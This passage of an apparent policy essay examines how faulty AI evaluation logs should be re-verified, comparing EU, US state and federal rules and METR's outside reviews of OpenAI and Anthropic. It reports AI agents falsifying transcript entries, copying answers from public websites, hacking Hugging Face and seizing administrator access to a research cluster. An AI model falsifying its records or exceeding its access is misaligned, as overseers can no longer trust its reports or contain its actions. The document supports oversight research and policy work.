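- Twelve contain false entries.
- Eight break off before the end. Together with the 12 that contain false entries, they account for the other 16 doubtful passes.

They also have to consider the 465 logs that nobody has questioned. Suppose they read 60 of these at random, find nothing wrong, and would have noticed 80% of any false entries. At 95% confidence, up to about two dozen of the 465 could still be altered. A scanner could read them all. Suppose ten are altered, and the scanner performs as well as the GPT-5.4 scanner did on exposed answers, where it caught 70% of faults and raised false alarms on 16% of sound transcripts. It would catch seven of the altered logs, miss three, and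 wrongly flag about 73 sound ones. People could check the 80 flagged logs in a reasonable time.

Re-scoring can settle the 15 logs with minor gaps. Suppose a corrected scorer confirms nine of the 12 passes and finds that the model copied the answer from a public website in the other three. The evaluators now have 272 + 9 = 281 confirmed passes and 20 unresolved runs, so the score must be between 56.2% and 60.2%. Re-scoring can't narrow the range further, because the evidence it needs is false or missing.

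They have to re-run the tasks for the 20 unresolved runs. First they should confirm that each task has a solution and that the environment is sealed, which Anthropic now asks outside testers to do before every evaluation. They should re-run all 20, including the four that the scorer had failed, because re-running only the 16 passes could lower the score but never raise it. The outside review at Byron had the opposite bias because it covered only rejected welds.

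If eight of the 20 re-runs succeed, the score becomes 289 out of 500, or 57.8%. The number of successes would typically vary by about two through chance, which would change the overall score by less than half a percentage point. The new results replace the lost ones but don't show what happened in the original runs.

The new figure also mixes old runs with new ones, which makes sense only if the repaired test is as hard as the original. To check, the evaluators could also re-run 100 of the tasks whose logs are sound. Suppose the model originally passed 58 of these. If it now passes 55, chance could easily explain the difference. If it now passes 40, the repair has probably changed the test, and they should re-run all 500.

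Dropping the 35 doubtful runs and reporting 272 passes out of 465, or 58.5%, would be much less work. It would be fair if logs became doubtful at random, but that doesn't appear to be the case here. The model succeeded in only 40% of the re-runs, which suggests that the unresolved tasks were harder than average, so dropping them makes the model look slightly more capable than it is. The bias could also go the other way. If the longest logs are the most likely to be cut short, and the model's hardest successes take the longest, dropping those runs will remove the successes that matter most.

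The effect on the model's apparent conduct is much larger. Suppose the model broke the rules in 14 of the 465 runs with sound logs, or 3%. Adding the 12 runs with false entries and the three with copied answers brings the total to at least 29 out of 500, or 5.8%. If the model also broke the rules in the eight runs whose logs broke off, the rate would be 7.4%. By dropping the 35 doubtful runs, the developer would cut the reported rate of rule-breaking roughly in half and leave out every run in which the model had falsified its log.

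## Who can require an AI evaluation to be redone

The developer in the worked example re-ran 20 tasks because its own evaluators thought it should. Suppose it didn't want to. The developer adds safeguards to any model that scores above 60% on the hacking test. This model scored exactly 60%, and customers are already using it without the safeguards. Because 35 logs are doubtful, the true score could be between 54.4% and 61.4%. The NRC could order a nuclear plant's owner to resolve this kind of doubt, but whether anyone can require an AI developer to do so depends on where it sells the model and what it has promised.

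### The European Union

European law comes closest to requiring developers to redo an evaluation. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with large cyberattacks. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable.

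A signatory must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's explanation has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include a serious incident or near miss with the model or a similar one, developments that cast doubt on whether test results hold outside the test, and any sign that the risk assessment was materially inaccurate. The update must be based on a full new risk assessment, so the developer can't simply correct a number.

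Under the European test, a faulty record is enough if the case for release depended on it. The 35 logs qualify because they could move the score across the 60% threshold. If the threshold were 50%, the model would already have had its safeguards and the same logs would probably not matter. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous, so this test is easier to meet than the Callaway one.

The main weakness is that the developer judges first, and often nobody else knows that the logs are bad. The code also allows a "reasonable" time for the update. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, so a fault might come to light then anyway.

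The AI Office can have a model re-evaluated without waiting for the developer to act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and, if they don't show whether the developer has complied, to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. A developer that supplies misleading documents or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

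### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. The law has no general requirement to repeat an assessment that turns out to be wrong, so a developer must do so only if its own framework requires it.

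That gives developers a reason to promise less. According to the commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had created, alongside its older safety policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when testing methods change every few months, but it leaves the state with less to enforce.

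SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This exception would cover a developer that honestly published the 60% score. If the developer kept citing the score after learning about the logs, it would have more difficulty claiming good faith. The ban may stop a company from repeating a doubtful result, but the company can comply by no longer mentioning it.

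Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but this duty does not require them to repeat a test. One category of incident covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The category excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The false entries in the ExploitGym transcripts could arguably qualify, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. A log cut short by a software fault would not qualify.

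The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. On the earlier figures, 500 attempts at very long tasks could cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million, so the fine won't do much to deter a developer that expects to get away with a bad result.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was in use and five years after. It would not have required anyone to redo an evaluation. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced that text with duties close to California's, though developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

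### The federal government

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. It deals with models before release, so it is little help when an evaluation is found unreliable later. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check whether a faulty record triggers any action.

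The government can also act through export controls. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Officials could presumably use the same power when a model's evaluation is discredited, but they could also use it when the evaluation is sound, and developers have no published standard to meet.

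Congress may still change this. A draft bill that leaked from Anthropic would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. Calvin objected that the bill would make it very hard for the government to block a model, although Amodei had argued in June that the government should have the power to block releases.

### METR's terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most outside scrutiny in 2026 happened because a company allowed it. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI did not have to publish so much about the attack and voluntarily let in METR and Redwood Research.

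The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR had described what it wanted. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the main items: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI gave METR less than this, and Anthropic promised it more.

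| | OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Anthropic, from September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, within dates that OpenAI set | Four incidents, with access to transcripts from outside that period |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | Employees may share confidential information |
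| Publication | OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information | No veto and only narrow redactions, under terms announced in October |

OpenAI ended the review period on 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. That cutoff was reasonable for studying the attack, but not for finding the extent of condition. Over the next six days, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and METR had no mandate to examine that incident. The agreement also excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May, the company's safeguards and its planned fixes. OpenAI itself added one of the seven questions, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct.

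OpenAI also chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR's draft reports pointed out the limits of this set, the company invited the investigators back and supplied 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which they already had. Few owners in the nuclear cases were as accommodating, but METR could ask for more data only because OpenAI was willing to keep talking.

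The most serious gap was that METR couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't do resampling experiments like those Anthropic ran on Mythos 5, and had to rely on what the agents had written and done.

METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. Its private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

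Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers improved during the autumn. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters article from October, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic then gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

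These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of reviewer, and those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers who learn that a model has had an outside review should find out the reviewer's tier.

The first eight weeks of the incident investigation would have ended by late November. METR's large report on Anthropic that month covered how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, not the incident. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For that project Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a much wider right than the one it announced in October. METR could disclose only that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them.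 The public therefore has METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning.

### Whether this counts as independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

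His point about authority is the strongest. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send those supervisors away. The number of evaluators matters too. The NRC had 13 people examining the Comanche Peak response team's work in a single month, in addition to the team's own outside inspectors. Of the four senses of independence, the only one METR clearly had at OpenAI was the first, since it had taken no part in the original work. It took no fee, but it needs companies to keep inviting it.

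METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its substantive conclusions. They are a fair reason to accept poor terms once, since without the visit the public would probably not know that agents had falsified their transcripts. But when a reviewer needs companies to keep inviting it, readers should give more weight to its criticisms than to its reassurances.

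In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Her reasons are that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled ways to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Even a fully independent reviewer of an AI model may therefore have no equivalent of the drawing and weld code that the second inspectors at Byron used. Vague claims would also weaken the European duty, since it is hard to tell when new evidence has undermined an imprecise explanation.

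### When a reviewer rejects the reasoning

Anthropic publishes risk reports that argue its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR reviewed several of them in 2026. METR judged each report's argument separately from its conclusion.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work in ways that led to disaster. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It was more confident in that conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

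That last piece of evidence resembles an owner's appeal to years of trouble-free service. It is useful if a dangerous model would probably have caused visible trouble by then. However, an early version of the same model broke into a stranger's machine during a test in January, and Anthropic didn't find out until August. This doesn't refute METR's argument, because the break-in happened in a test rather than in public use, but it shows that incidents can go unnoticed for months.

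METR was harsher about Anthropic's February report on whether its models could automate research and development. Anthropic's case relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR thought the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which hardly changes the total but is the same mistake as counting a blank inspection form as a pass.

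On that evidence alone, METR (2026) would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The absence of public reports is weaker evidence than the tests, because a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it.

Anthropic revised both reports while METR was reviewing them. METR published separate assessments of the old and new versions, with an account of the differences, and advised readers to use its review of the original February report. Readers can therefore see what changed after an outsider objected. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC had to take sworn testimony to learn this.

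The two autumn reviews of Anthropic's August report were based on very different levels of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the company's internal report, while the other review drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

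In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement matters because such a threshold is supposed to prompt action before the risk is high. METR can publish its view, but it can't make Anthropic repeat the assessment.

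Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a risk report. Its members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report.

### What happens to the model in the meantime

While evaluators redo the work, a developer can leave the model in use, add safeguards, restrict who may use it, or withdraw it.

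Anthropic gave two arguments that support continued use after its hacking incidents. It thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that were switched off for the tests. Anthropic tried those safeguards on the three main incidents and found that the classifiers that screen for hacking would have blocked all three, and the ones that screen its coding product's automatic actions would have blocked two.

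Three known incidents are too few to show how many such attacks the classifiers would miss. A safeguard also helps only with the danger it was built for, so a hacking classifier cannot replace a doubtful evaluation of honesty.

Safeguards also block some legitimate work. Amodei has acknowledged that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's biological safeguards are. Suppose a model earns $20 million a week and a re-run takes two weeks. Withdrawing the model during the re-run costs $40 million, while safeguards that wrongly block 3% of its business cost $1.2 million. If the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm, withdrawal is worth the extra $38.8 million only when the expected harm without safeguards exceeds $388 million over the two weeks. Safeguards will be the better choice for most doubts about a test score, but they may not be for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

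Restricted access is a middle option. Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to selected partners, for defensive security work, until it had stronger safeguards in June. A developer could restrict a released model in a similar way, although this would harm customers who had built products on it.

A developer can easily withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but withdrawal is nearly impossible once people have downloaded the model. Withdrawal can also hinder re-verification. OpenAI locked away its research model as a sensible precaution, but this deprived METR of the best way to test why the agents had behaved as they did. A developer that withdraws a model should keep a sealed copy that investigators can run, much as the NRC made Zimmer's owner keep its quality documents after the project ended.

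Developers can also change how they test while an inquiry is under way. Anthropic announced its first security and training changes at the end of August, before it had finished analysing the incidents and while it was still planning METR's review. An open internet connection had to be closed immediately. Changes to training are more likely to address the wrong cause, and Anthropic did revise its diagnosis within weeks.

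### Should approval lapse with its evidence?

A stricter rule would treat a release as approved only while the evidence for it remains sound. If a material part of the evaluation proved unsound, the developer would lose permission to sell the model until it had replaced that part. Nuclear licensing follows the same principle, although even nuclear licences don't lapse automatically, and the NRC had to vote to suspend the one at Diablo Canyon.

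The case for such a rule is in some ways stronger for AI than for nuclear plants. Many re-runs take only days or weeks. The developer holds the transcripts, the model and the test environment, so outsiders can rarely prove that a fault matters. Pipeline operators have until 2035 to confirm some old lines, but AI developers replace their models within months. If a doubt about an evaluation takes a year to resolve, the developer may have replaced the model by then.

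Faults in evaluations are common, as AISI's and CAISI's searches for cheating showed. A rule that any defect ends approval would take every leading model off the market, so the rule needs a materiality test like the European one, applied by someone other than the developer. METR's review of the February report shows that a conclusion can hold up without the evidence originally given for it, so the developer should be able to submit other evidence before the approval lapses.

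The most difficult objection to a lapse rule is that it would punish companies for looking for faults. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own transcripts. Suppose a company knows that it would lose $40 million in sales if it found a material fault, and that there is a 5% chance of someone else exposing the fault if it doesn't look. Looking makes financial sense only if exposure would cost the company more than $800 million. California's $1 million fine is far below that. The maximum European fine would exceed $800 million for a company with turnover above about $27 billion, but a company that never re-reads its transcripts may never have the "reasonable grounds" that trigger its duty to update. A lapse rule would therefore need regular compulsory searches, and probably lighter treatment for faults that companies report themselves.

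The pipeline rule suggests a milder version. An operator without good records can skip the pressure test if it lowers the pipeline's pressure. A developer with a doubtful capability score could likewise keep selling the model if it assumed the worst credible score and added the safeguards that score required. In the example, it would treat the model as scoring 61.4% until it had re-run the tests, and could remove the added safeguards if the new score was below the threshold. This approach would remove most of the penalty for looking for problems. A doubtful test of conduct provides no such number, but the developer could require human approval for risky actions or cut off the model's internet access.

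Any rule about release would still not cover some of the models that caused the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's three main incidents involved another internal model. Neither model was on sale, so neither had a release approval that could lapse.
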